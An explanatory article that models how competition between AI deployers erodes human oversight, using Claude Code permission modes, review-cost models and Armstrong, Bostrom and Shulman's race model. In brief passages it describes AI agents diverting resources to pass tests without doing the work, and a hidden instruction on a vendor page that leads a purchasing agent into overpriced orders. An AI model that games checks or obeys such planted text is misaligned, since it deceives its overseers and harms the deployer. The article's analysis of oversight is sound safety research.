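# How competition affects the degree of human oversight of AI: models with a continuous choice

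## Human oversight as a matter of degree

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the work people do to check and control it. A person may approve or refuse a proposed action, watch the system run and stop it if necessary, or review the results later and correct them. The company, laboratory or state that uses the system, here called the deployer, decides how much of this work to do. Review takes money and time, so a deployer may fear that a rival who reviews less will move faster. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists limits on an AI system's permissions and access among the safeguards that deployers may feel pressure to cut. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can be used to study how far this pressure reduces oversight.

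Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a small example of how human oversight can vary by degree. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the program edits files and runs shell commands on the user's computer until it finishes. Under the original default, the user had to approve every file change and every shell command, so nobody could start a long task and walk away (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Users who found this too slow could switch the permission checks off. Anthropic's current manual, *permission modes*, lists several modes between these extremes, each with a different balance of convenience and oversight. In one, the agent edits files in its working folder freely and the user reviews the changes afterwards. In auto mode, a second AI model, a classifier, checks actions in the user's place and blocks those that look dangerous. Auto mode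 became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

Speed is a large part of the reason for reducing human oversight. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck writes for Anthropic that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. She adds that skipping the checks is faster but lets through hostile instructions and occasional deletions of important things. Anthropic also reports that among its business customers, users of auto mode deliver about 25% more code changes, but this comparison does not separate the effect of the mode from the habits of the teams that adopt it.

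### The settings of the dial

The user of a coding agent can vary how many actions a person reviews, how closely the person looks, and whether the review comes before or after the action takes effect.

The *oversight share*, s, is the fraction of an AI system's actions that a person reviews or approves before they take effect. It ranges from 0 to 1. *Autonomy*, a, is the fraction that takes effect without such review or approval, so a = 1 − s. If a person reviews 30 of an agent's 100 commands before they take effect, s is 0.3 and a is 0.7. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) use a in the same sense in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. An *approval gate* is a point at which the system must stop until a person agrees. A deployer raises s by adding gates and lowers it by removing them.

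*READY or Not* (2026), a study of AI agents in companies, measured the share of cases that each deployment policy sent to a human reviewer. When human review was assumed to succeed 80% of the time, the policies sent 76.3% of cases to review on average, and 311 of the 496 policies sent every case. When the assumed success rate was 90%, the average was 23 percentage points lower.

The share s counts only oversight by people, so switching from manual approval to auto mode lowers s even if the classifier stops more dangerous commands than the user did. It also gives a trivial command the same weight as deleting a database. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that a sensible deployer sets a separate level of autonomy for each class of action, which would make a single s a summary of many decisions.

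How closely people review actions is harder to observe. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the program presents before it starts work. This gap is consistent with people reading plans and approving commands without reading them, but it is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are probably harmless, as Anthropic concedes, and users may reject plans as a matter of taste. *Effective oversight* is the share of actions for which a person would catch an error, and it can be far below the share formally sent for approval. It may even fall as s rises, because reviewers tire. In the simulations in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), safety peaks when people review fewer than all actions.

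The timing of review matters most when nobody can undo the action. Reviewing afterwards is reasonable for a file edit, which a user can reverse the next morning, but not for a payment or a missile strike. Military debates use the term "human-on-the-loop" for a weaker kind of control, which *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) defines as a person's ability to override a machine's action. The same article notes that the United States directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without specifying which level is appropriate. Under the definition above, human-on-the-loop supervision adds to s only if the person reviews the action before it takes effect.

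Calling an AI model either a "tool" or an "agent" leaves out the intermediate degrees of human oversight. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, finds that writers on human-AI collaboration waver between treating AI models as extensions of human plans and treating them as agents in their own right. Claude Code fits the first description with every check on and the second with the checks off, although the underlying model may be the same.

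Some game theory also reduces the choice to two options. In one scenario from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic dilemmas for testing language models, a defence minister faces a rival state and a new class of autonomous weapons. The minister can only commit to verifiable limits or accelerate. In a game like this, each player must choose one option or randomise between the two. To show whether competition reduces oversight only partway, a model has to include intermediate levels of oversight as choices.

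### Best responses and equilibrium

In a *race model*, rivals gain speed by giving up safety. In this invented example, two companies sell the same AI service and divide a yearly profit of 100 million dollars. Each sets its oversight share at 1, ½ or 0. If their shares are equal, each company gets 50 million. For each step a company goes below its rival, it works faster and takes 12 million of the rival's profit. Unreviewed errors cost the company that makes them 8 million at an oversight share of ½ and 28 million at 0. Review slows a company down but has no other cost. The table shows one company's profit.

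| Own oversight share | Rival at 1 | Rival at ½ | Rival at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 38 | 26 |
| ½ | 54 | 42 | 30 |
| 0 | 46 | 34 | 22 |

A company's *best response* is the choice that earns it the most given its rival's choice. The highest number in every column is in the middle row, so the best response is always ½. The rival faces the same table, so both companies choose ½ and earn 42 each. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no company can gain by changing only its own. A company that went back to full review while its rival stayed at ½ would earn 38 instead of 42.

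Both companies could do better if a rule forced them to use the same oversight share. They would compare 50 at full review with 42 at ½ and 22 at none, and pick full review. The *coordinated level* is the share that deployers would pick if all had to use the same one. It reflects only the deployers' own profits. The table leaves out people outside the two companies who suffer from unreviewed errors, and they might want more review than the coordinated level provides.

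The result depends on how much profit each step shifts to the company that takes it. Going from full review to ½ costs a company 8 in errors, and going from ½ to none costs a further 20. If each step brings in only 5, neither pays and both companies keep full review. At 12, only the first step pays. At 25, both pay, and the companies end with no review and a profit of 22 each. The race literature calls the strength of this effect *decisiveness*, meaning how strongly a small lead in speed raises a deployer's chance of winning or its share of the market.

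In this example the best response never depends on what the rival does. In other games it often does, and there can then be several equilibria. Hila objects that the Nash equilibrium is a mathematical device with little bearing on how people actually settle, and that the theory does not determine which of several equilibria will occur. This is a serious objection to treating an equilibrium as a forecast. An equilibrium is a set of choices that could persist once reached, and how players reach it needs a separate explanation.

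Real deployers are not confined to three settings, so let the oversight share s take any value from 0 to 1. The *floor* is the lowest possible value of s, which is zero or, where the law requires some review, the legal minimum. For example, Darapaneni and colleagues set autonomy at zero, whatever the cost, for decisions with legal effect on a person under European data protection law. In an *intermediate equilibrium*, s lies strictly between the floor and full review. The question is whether rivals end up at the floor, at an intermediate equilibrium or at full review, and which assumptions lead to each outcome.

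### What "race to the bottom" can mean

People use the phrase for three outcomes. In one, competition drives the oversight share to zero, or to whatever floor the law sets. In another, the share falls a long way and then stays at a low but stable level, because the next cut would cost a deployer more than the extra speed brings in. In the third, the share only has to end up below the coordinated level, whatever that level is.

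These outcomes can occur separately. Deployers might settle at 0.9 when all of them would prefer 1, which leaves each of them worse off but is far from the bottom. They might also drop review entirely for a harmless job such as reformatting text, and none would regret it, since they would have chosen zero together as well. In the invented game with a step worth 12, the companies stop at ½, above the floor but below the coordinated level. The outcomes also call for different remedies, because an agreement among deployers can repair a shortfall from their coordinated level but does nothing for bystanders if that level is too low for them.

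Arguments about military AI tend to focus on competition removing human oversight altogether. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues, without a formal model, that commanders in an arms race will conclude that faster and perhaps cheaper AI systems should replace human operators. Its proposed remedy, though, is a form of coordination, in which each nation insists that its adversaries keep human control over their weapons. Economic work more often compares what competitors choose with what they would choose together. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), firms choose how much of their work to automate, and they automate more than they would if they acted together, even though every firm can see the damage to workers' incomes and to the spending that firms depend on. The model's variable is the rate of automation, and a firm can automate a task and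 still have a person approve each result, so the finding applies to oversight only by analogy.

### What published models cover

In race models, rivals make choices about safety or speed rather than human review. In the best-known one, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, they choose a level of safety. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors show that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms each choose a development speed at every date, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). That choice is continuous, like the oversight share.

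Reading either variable as oversight requires the extra assumption that review is what slows a deployer down. This is plausible for a coding agent that waits for approval at every command. It is less plausible for a laboratory that speeds up by buying more computers, or one that cuts its safety research but keeps all its approval gates.

Models of human review include the degree of oversight, or a similar variable, but most leave out competition. Darapaneni and colleagues choose the level of autonomy that minimises one organisation's costs, and acknowledge that they assume a single organisation. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) examines how often a person must step in at each stage of a workflow to maintain quality at the lowest cost of review. *The Oversight Game* (2025) has two players, an AI agent that either acts or asks and the human who oversees it, but they are not competitors.

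A few models come close to combining competition with a continuous choice of oversight. In *Cognitive Debt* (2026), people are penalised when their output falls below the average, which leads them to rely on AI more than is good for them collectively. Hila reaches a similar result for users whose individually sensible delegation creates a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Neither model has competing deployers who choose what share of AI output humans review. In *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025), AI agents that serve users choose how much effort to put into checking answers. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) includes a probability of human override. As the probability that consumers ignore an AI shopping assistant's recommendation rises from 0% to 50%, the harm from exploitation falls from 37.1% to 15.1%. However,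 the modellers set this probability rather than letting anyone in the market choose it.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, comes closest. In his model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert part of it to a task the owners never authorised, such as passing a test without doing the work. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, to make diversion less attractive. Pinter also calls his variable s, but it measures the intensity of verification, which has no upper limit, rather than a share of actions.

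Verification reduces diversion, but Pinter finds that owners acting independently may already pay for enough of it, or even too much. If every firm increases verification at once, the AI agents do more useful work, firms want more workers, and the resulting higher wages offset part of the gain each owner expected. Without any common danger, a small coordinated cut in verification would raise human welfare. If diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits everyone, extra verification has benefits that no single owner counts, and either effect may be larger. The firms affect each other only through wages and the shared risk, and none gets ahead of another by verifying less, so the model does not describe a race. It does show that whether firms verify too little or too much depends on how they compete.

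No arXiv preprint up to November 2026 seems to model rival deployers who each choose an oversight share, though such a model may exist in economics journals or on SSRN. Without one, an answer has to combine the two literatures, using race models to describe how a prize or market responds to a lead in speed, and review models for the cost of checking an action and the expected harm from leaving it unchecked.

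## How much review one deployer chooses without rivals

A deployer with no rivals still has a reason to leave some actions unreviewed, because review costs money and many errors do little damage. The share of actions it would review without rivals is the baseline for measuring the effect of competition, which reduces oversight only if it pushes the share below that baseline.

Darapaneni and colleagues offer a small cost model of this choice. Reviewing one action costs c_r. An unreviewed action does expected harm h, which is the chance of an error multiplied by the damage it would cause. A third number, β (beta), measures how strongly errors spread through other actions that nobody reviewed. At autonomy a, the average cost per action is

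T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + βa)

The first term is the cost of reviewing the share 1 − a of actions. The second is the harm from the remaining share a, and the factor in brackets raises the harm per unreviewed action as a grows. If β is 1.5, an unreviewed action does harm h when people review nearly everything else, and 2.5 times h when they review nothing.

The book illustrates spreading with an invented purchasing agent that may reorder supplies worth up to 50,000 rupees at a time. A vendor's catalogue page contains hidden instructions to treat a competitor's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows them and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have placed one bad order.

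### When errors do not spread

When β is zero, the cost is linear in a, with T(a) = c_r − (c_r − h)a. Each unreviewed action saves c_r and adds h to the cost, however many others go unreviewed. The deployer therefore reviews everything if h is greater than c_r and nothing if h is smaller.

Factories have used this rule for decades. According to Michel Baudin's blog (2017), the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986 that a buyer compare the fraction of defective parts with a tipping point, which is the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. If inspecting a part costs $1 and accepting a defective one costs $20, the tipping point is 5%. The buyer should inspect every part if more than 5% are defective, and none if fewer are.

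Reviewers' mistakes raise the threshold for review but do not remove it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) considers a reviewer who leaves some items wrong. Review is then worthwhile only if the chance of an error exceeds the reviewer's residual error rate plus the ratio of the review cost to the loss from an error. With the same $1 review cost and $20 loss, a reviewer who leaves 2% of items wrong raises the threshold from 5% to 7%.

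The rule is all-or-nothing only for items that look equally risky. A deployer that can estimate the chance of error for each item would send the riskier ones to a person and accept the rest, so its oversight share could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The cost model treats all actions as alike, which rules this out, and its intermediate shares come entirely from spreading.

### When errors spread

When β is above zero, dropping review of one more action still saves c_r, but the harm it adds is h + 2βha. Part of this is the harm the action does itself, h(1 + βa). The rest, βha, is the extra harm it brings to actions that were already unreviewed. The total grows with a, so the deployer keeps cutting review until the added harm equals c_r:

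a* = (c_r − h) / (2βh)

A result below 0 means full review, and a result above 1 means no review. The result depends only on β and the ratio of h to c_r. The table uses β = 1.5, as Darapaneni and colleagues do, and measures harm and cost in units of c_r, so reviewing every action costs 1.

| Harm relative to review cost, h/c_r | Best autonomy, a* | Oversight share, s | Expected harm per action | Total cost per action |
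|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The book works through three of these cases. A low-stakes agent has an a* of 0.78, a medium-stakes agent has an a* of 0.08, and a high-stakes agent, whose h is above c_r, gets full review. The book describes the low-stakes agent's harm as a third of the review cost, but an exact third gives an a* of 0.67, and 0.78 requires a ratio of 0.30.

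The claim that full autonomy is not optimal once errors spread is a larger mistake. Dropping the last review adds harm of h(1 + 2β), which is 4h here. If h is at most a quarter of c_r, this harm is no greater than the cost of the review, so even in this model a deployer without rivals does best with no review at all.

The cost curve is also very flat around some of these optima. At a ratio of 0.8, the best choice costs 0.99, against 1.00 for reviewing everything. At 0.30, it costs 0.73, against 0.75 for reviewing nothing. In these cases a deployer loses little by following the simple rule, and a small outside advantage from speed could change its oversight share a lot.

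Borrowing from Gordon and Loeb's work on information security, Darapaneni and colleagues also suggest that spending on protection should not exceed about 37% of the expected loss. But in their own delegation model, the cheapest policy at a ratio of 0.8 spends 0.92 on review to guard against a loss of 2.00, which is 46%. Review in this model does not fit Gordon and Loeb's assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach.

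A deployer can also choose how thoroughly to check each output, and an intermediate amount of checking can be best even when all outputs are equally likely to contain errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who decides how many minutes to spend checking an AI draft. This time measures how thorough the review is, not what share of actions is reviewed. The longer the worker has looked without finding an error, the less another minute is worth. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. The worker checks for about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts are defective, and for less than one minute if 1% are.

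Lijo also tested whether an AI reviewer would adjust its effort this way. One Claude model checked briefs containing nine financial figures, and its prompt stated the cost of each lookup and each missed error. When Lijo told it the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either all nine figures or none. Lijo estimates that partial checking would have been slightly better near the break-even point, by less than four or five minutes per draft. The test covers a single AI model given explicit costs, so it doesn't show how people behave, but the result fits the flat cost curve, on which ignoring the middle settings makes little difference.

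### What shifts the baseline

Higher stakes raise h, which reduces a*. If h rises from 0.30 to 0.50 of the review cost, the best oversight share rises from 0.22 to 0.67. Stronger spreading also reduces a*, as long as a* is in the intermediate range.

Cheaper review also leads to more review, because it raises the ratio of harm to review cost. If a better interface cuts the cost of checking an action by 40%, an agent that started at a ratio of 0.30 moves to 0.50, and the deployer triples the share it reviews. In some work, review is already cheap enough to check everything. *The Checking Problem* (2026) gives the example of extracting fields from documents, where checking costs so much less than producing the output that an AI tool is worth its cost even at full review. For other work, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the cost of automation to keep falling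 while human time limits how far the cost of verification can fall.

Better AI models make errors less often, which lowers h and raises a*. Suppose review costs $1 per action, an error costs $20 and β is 1.5. At an error rate of 5%, h is $1 and a lone deployer reviews everything. If the error rate falls to a quarter of that, 1.25%, h is 25 cents and the deployer reviews nothing. But h may not fall if the deployer gives the better model riskier tasks.

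Over that same range the expected harm per action rises from zero to 63 cents, because the deployer cuts review faster than errors decline. Its total cost still falls, from $1 to 63 cents. Accidents can therefore increase even when a deployer has no competitor and is minimising its own costs. The starting figure of zero depends on the assumption that reviewers catch every error, and the rise does not appear in every cost model. In Lijo's model, the share of drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85% as AI models improve, and falls only once the worker stops checking.

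Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, find effects in the same directions with a more general model. The best level of automation falls when failures are more likely or more severe, when automation does more to turn a failure into harm, and when oversight costs less. Their automation variable is broader than a. It is the highest of three scores, which rate who makes the decision, how easily a person can override the system, and how quickly anyone detects a failure. The agreement adds little independent support, because they too assume that each further step of automation is at least as dangerous as the one before.

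Their main example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 when new software reactivated old code. They calculate that faster shutdown controls and human approval of unusual orders would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million. That figure assumes a 15% chance that a failure causes harm under tighter oversight, and a 98% probability of failure that they inferred from this one disaster. The calculation shows how the formula works but is not an estimate of what oversight would have saved.

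### Efficient loosening and competitive erosion

A fall in the oversight share is *efficient loosening* if errors became rarer or less damaging, or review became more expensive, and the deployer would have made the same cut without rivals. It is *competitive erosion* if rivals' choices lead the deployer to review less than it would alone, with h, c_r and β unchanged. "Efficient" refers only to the deployer's own costs.

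Suppose a company cuts its oversight share from 0.92 to 0.22 after installing a new AI model. If the new model reduced h from 0.80 to 0.30 of the review cost, the whole cut is efficient. If h fell only to 0.50, a lone deployer would have cut the share only to 0.67, and something else must explain the rest of the cut. If h did not change, the cut raises the company's cost per action from 0.99 to about 1.57, and it makes sense only if the company gains something the cost model leaves out, such as business taken from a slower rival. An observer who sees only the oversight share cannot tell which case applies.

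This baseline equals the coordinated level when greater speed only moves profit from one rival to another and errors hurt only the deployer that makes them. If all deployers review the same share, none gains a lead, so they have only costs to compare.

Examples of people loosening oversight without an obvious rival are easy to find. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study of Claude Code in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users granted more autonomy. These users were deciding for themselves how closely to watch an agent. Growing trust, a better product and more ambitious tasks may all have contributed, and some users may have been under competitive pressure that the study does not record. The pattern is therefore consistent with efficient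 loosening but does not prove it.

Reviewing too much is also a mistake. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes under-delegation as using an expensive engineer for repetitive, well-verified work that an agent could do safely, and over-delegation as assigning an agent work that is hard to check or could cause widespread damage. A company that corrected under-delegation would lower its oversight share and be better off.

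A sudden drop in review is no stronger evidence of competition than a gradual one. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a single worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how closely to verify the result. Small changes in circumstances can abruptly shift the worker's best choice. The all-or-nothing rule also produces an abrupt change when h crosses c_r.

Deployers can also loosen review by misjudging the risk. In another arm of Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer was told that 3% of drafts contained an error when the true figure was 30%. It looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it was given the true rate, it always checked and no error got through. A deployer that believes its supplier's optimistic accuracy figures could therefore review less than its own baseline even without rivals. Finding the true rate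 also takes review. Lijo calculates that a deployer would have to check 352 drafts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is under 0.85%.

### What the cost model leaves out

Nobody has estimated the parameters, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge. They propose that readers log an agent's actions for a week, mark each as reviewed or not and as correct or harmful, and use the log to estimate h/c_r and β. A week may be too short to capture the rare, severe errors that can account for most of h. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) does part of this estimation, using the log of a real business process to trace how the safe completion of cases changes with the number of times a person steps in. Its predictions of the accuracy of unreviewed steps were off by an average of 3.4 percentage points. It does not estimate the harm errors cause, so it cannot supply h.

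The model also treats h as the deployer's own loss, although Catalini and colleagues argue that deploying AI without verification can be rational for the deployer because much of the risk falls on others. It assumes that reviewers never tire, catch every error and are available in any number at a constant price.

This model leaves out speed and rivals. For a lone deployer, c_r can include the cost of the delay that review causes. With a rival, that cost depends on how fast the rival moves, which depends on how much the rival reviews, so a fixed c_r can't represent it.

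## A race with one winner, derived step by step

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which the only drawback of safety is that it slows a team down. A team without rivals would therefore choose full safety, so any safety the teams give up when they race is due to competition.

In this model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability x, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ (mu). Each team then chooses a level of safety s, rather than an oversight share, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

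A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. At e = 0 the team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose one team has capability 0.7 and chooses safety 0.5, while another has capability 0.6 and chooses safety 0.3. Their scores are 0.2 and 0.3, so the weaker team wins by taking more risk, and its system has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. How often this can happen depends on μ. If μ is 10, ability can change a team's score by up to 10, while giving up all safety adds only 1. If μ is 0.1, ability hardly matters, and the team that cuts safety the most wins.

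### When no team knows its capability

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real position of AI researchers, who know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. All teams then face the same problem. In a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

To find s, let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon) while the others stay put. The cut adds ε to its score, which changes the result only if the team was trailing its best rival by less than ε. Capabilities spread evenly over a range of length μ, so the chance of this is ε/μ, however many rivals there are. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es. The cut therefore brings in

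gain = ε × es/μ

It also makes the team's system more dangerous, which matters only if the team wins:

loss = ε × 1/n

The team cuts as long as the gain is larger. The two are equal when

s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses full safety. Otherwise the chance of a disaster is 1 − s. The gain from cutting safety shrinks as s falls, because winning is worth less to a team whose system will probably fail. The loss stays at 1/n, so teams stop cutting safety before s reaches zero.

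With μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 when there are two teams and 0.2 when there are five. Since e cannot exceed 1, safety approaches zero only as μ approaches zero or n grows without limit.

The derivation compares only tiny changes, so a team might still gain from a large one. The table shows what one of two teams can expect if its rival stays at 0.5, again with μ = 1 and e = 1.

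| Own safety | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 0.405 | 0.243 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.595 | 0.238 |
| 0 | 0.875 | 0 |

Neither raising nor lowering its own safety gives a team more than 0.25. Yet if both teams chose full safety, each would win half the time with no risk of disaster, and so would expect 0.5. Full safety is not an equilibrium, because a team whose rival chooses it does best by lowering its own safety to about 0.82. That raises its expected payoff to 0.54 and cuts the rival's to 0.33. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the teams might move from full safety to the equilibrium gradually, each lowering its safety a little in response to the others.

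With five teams, each expects a payoff of 0.04 in equilibrium and 0.2 at full safety. The coordinated level is full safety for any values of μ, e and n, because no team gains a lead when all cut safety equally.

### When teams know more

Now let each team know its own capability but nobody else's. Armstrong and colleagues weigh gain against loss for each value of x and find

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

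again with a maximum of 1. For two teams with e = 1, this is half the team's capability. A team with x = 0.2 chooses 0.1, because it will probably lose, and an unsafe system costs it nothing if it loses.

A strong team expects to win, so it has more to lose from a failure. This gives it a reason to choose more safety than the 0.5 it chose without knowing its capability. But it also gains more from cutting safety. When every team gives up half its capability to safety, capabilities between 0 and 1 become scores between 0 and 0.5. The scores are twice as close together, so the same cut is twice as likely to overtake a rival. For the strongest possible team the two effects cancel, and it chooses 0.5, while every weaker team chooses less.

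The stronger of the two teams always wins. With μ = 1 its capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the chance of a disaster is 2/3, compared with 1/2 when nobody knew anything. The general formula for the chance of a disaster, as long as μ is below en − e + 1, is

1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

When every team knows every capability, the choice depends on Δ (delta), the gap between the strongest team and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to go below s − Δ, and it would then expect less than s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking no longer pays once es is at most Δ, so the leader can afford

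s = Δ/e

and chooses full safety if its lead is at least e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses 0.3, and a leader that is barely ahead gives up almost all safety.

The gap averages μ/(n + 1), so the chance of a disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e. When μ is above e, the formula has an added term, (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ), because widening the gap beyond e doesn't increase safety.

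The next table applies all these formulas, including the one for private information at high μ, to six races.

| Teams | μ | e | Disaster, no information | Disaster, own capability known | Disaster, all capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 0% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
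| 5 | 6 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.5% | 18.7% |

In every row, the outcome is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Such teams have to assume average odds, and at average odds cutting safety is often not worthwhile. Information shows some teams that it is worthwhile for them. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut safety, and if they know everyone's, the closely matched ones do. In three of the rows, uninformed teams already choose full safety, so information can only reduce it.

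Whether a race is more dangerous when teams know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the race. Armstrong and colleagues describe knowing only one's own capability as safer when enmity e = 1, but their formulas give identical risks for the two cases up to μ = 1 and differ only above it. When enmity is below 1 and μ is low, knowing everyone's capability is safer. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) later showed that the ranking also depends on decisiveness.

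Extra teams usually increase the danger, but the last two rows show an exception. When teams know only their own capability, a team takes risks only if its capability is below en − e + 1. The strongest team wins, so the winner has taken risks only if every team is below that threshold. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the threshold for two teams is 1.5, and both fall below it 6.3% of the time. For five teams the threshold rises to 3, but all five fall below it only 3.1% of the time. At μ = 2, the higher threshold outweighs the need for more teams to fall below it, and going from two teams to five raises the chance of a disaster from 19% to 44%.

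Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams should usually merge. Splitting teams would help only in special cases, and the new teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities.

### Reading safety as an oversight share

In the model, s is the chance that the winner's system avoids a disaster. It equals the share of actions that people review only if each project contains exactly one fatal error, the error is equally likely to be in any action, and reviewers always catch it when they review that action. Under these assumptions, s measures effective oversight, and a deployer that reviewed nothing would be certain to cause a disaster.

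That is an extreme assumption, and the result depends on it. Let q be the chance that a project contains a fatal error at all, so that a winner with oversight share s succeeds with probability 1 − q(1 − s). Balancing gain and loss as before gives

s = μ/(en) − (1 − q)/q

Setting q = 1 gives the original formula. With two deployers, μ = 1 and e = 1, the oversight share is 0.5 at q = 1, 0.25 at q = 0.8, and zero at q = 2/3 or below. With five deployers, it reaches zero at q = 5/6. Lowering q reduces oversight because each additional unreviewed action adds less danger and the prize is more likely to be worth having.

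On this reading, the race pushes oversight to zero well before errors become rare. At q = 0.5 both deployers review nothing and each expects 0.25, although each would expect 0.5 if both reviewed everything. Better AI can also make a disaster more likely. As q falls from 1 to 2/3, both deployers cut review so fast that the chance of a disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Further falls in q reduce the danger only after review has reached zero. A lone deployer minimising its costs could produce a similar rise in harm, but here the rise is due entirely to the rival.

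### Which assumptions matter

In the journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) make their advice conditional on the results holding in more realistic models. Changing one assumption at a time shows which results depend on each assumption.

The enmity e measures how much of the single prize's value the losers miss out on. If rivals share a market, e is lower, and s = μ/(en) rises in inverse proportion. For example, two teams with μ = 1 choose s = 0.5 when e = 1 and full safety when e = 0.5. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a deliberate form of sharing, in which the winner gives part of the prize to causes that the losers also value. This lowers the effective enmity.

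Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 pledge half the prize to causes they rate as 40% as bad as a disaster, on the scale that also measures enmity. Under the payoffs in Bova and colleagues' model, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625, and safety without information rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.44, even though the winner gives away half the prize. The pledge works only if every competitor signs and the winner pays, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to refuse.

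Each unit of safety also lowers a team's score by one unit. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's later account of the model, remarks that his description leaves it unclear how precautions affect performance. The exact rate matters little, because halving the speed lost to full safety would be equivalent to doubling μ. The assumption that the loss is linear matters more, because it means every step of review slows a team by the same amount.

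Suppose an agent takes one minute for each action and waits nine minutes for each review. It completes 6 actions an hour if a person reviews all of them, about 11 if a person reviews half, and 60 with no review, so about 49 of the 54 extra actions come from dropping the second half of the reviews. Now suppose a deployer's score is its capability plus its speed as a fraction of the unreviewed speed, and that a project without review still ends in certain disaster. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two deployers both keep full review, because the first cuts add too little speed to justify the risk. With μ = 0.1, they both review less than 1% of actions. The stable halfway point in the original model therefore depends on the assumption that speed rises in a straight line as review falls, as well as on the payoffs.

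Losers in the model cause no disasters, even if they cut their safety to zero. This assumption matters because losers can be very unsafe. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that when all capabilities are known and the top score always wins, the runner-up's safety is 1 − e times the leader's, so it is zero at e = 1. They also examine races in which the loser's safety affects the outcome. If winner and loser count equally and e = 1, two teams without information choose 0.25 instead of 0.5, because a winner bears only half the danger that its own cut creates and a loser does not mind spoiling the winner's success. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* goes further by assuming that a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys every laboratory's stake in the race.

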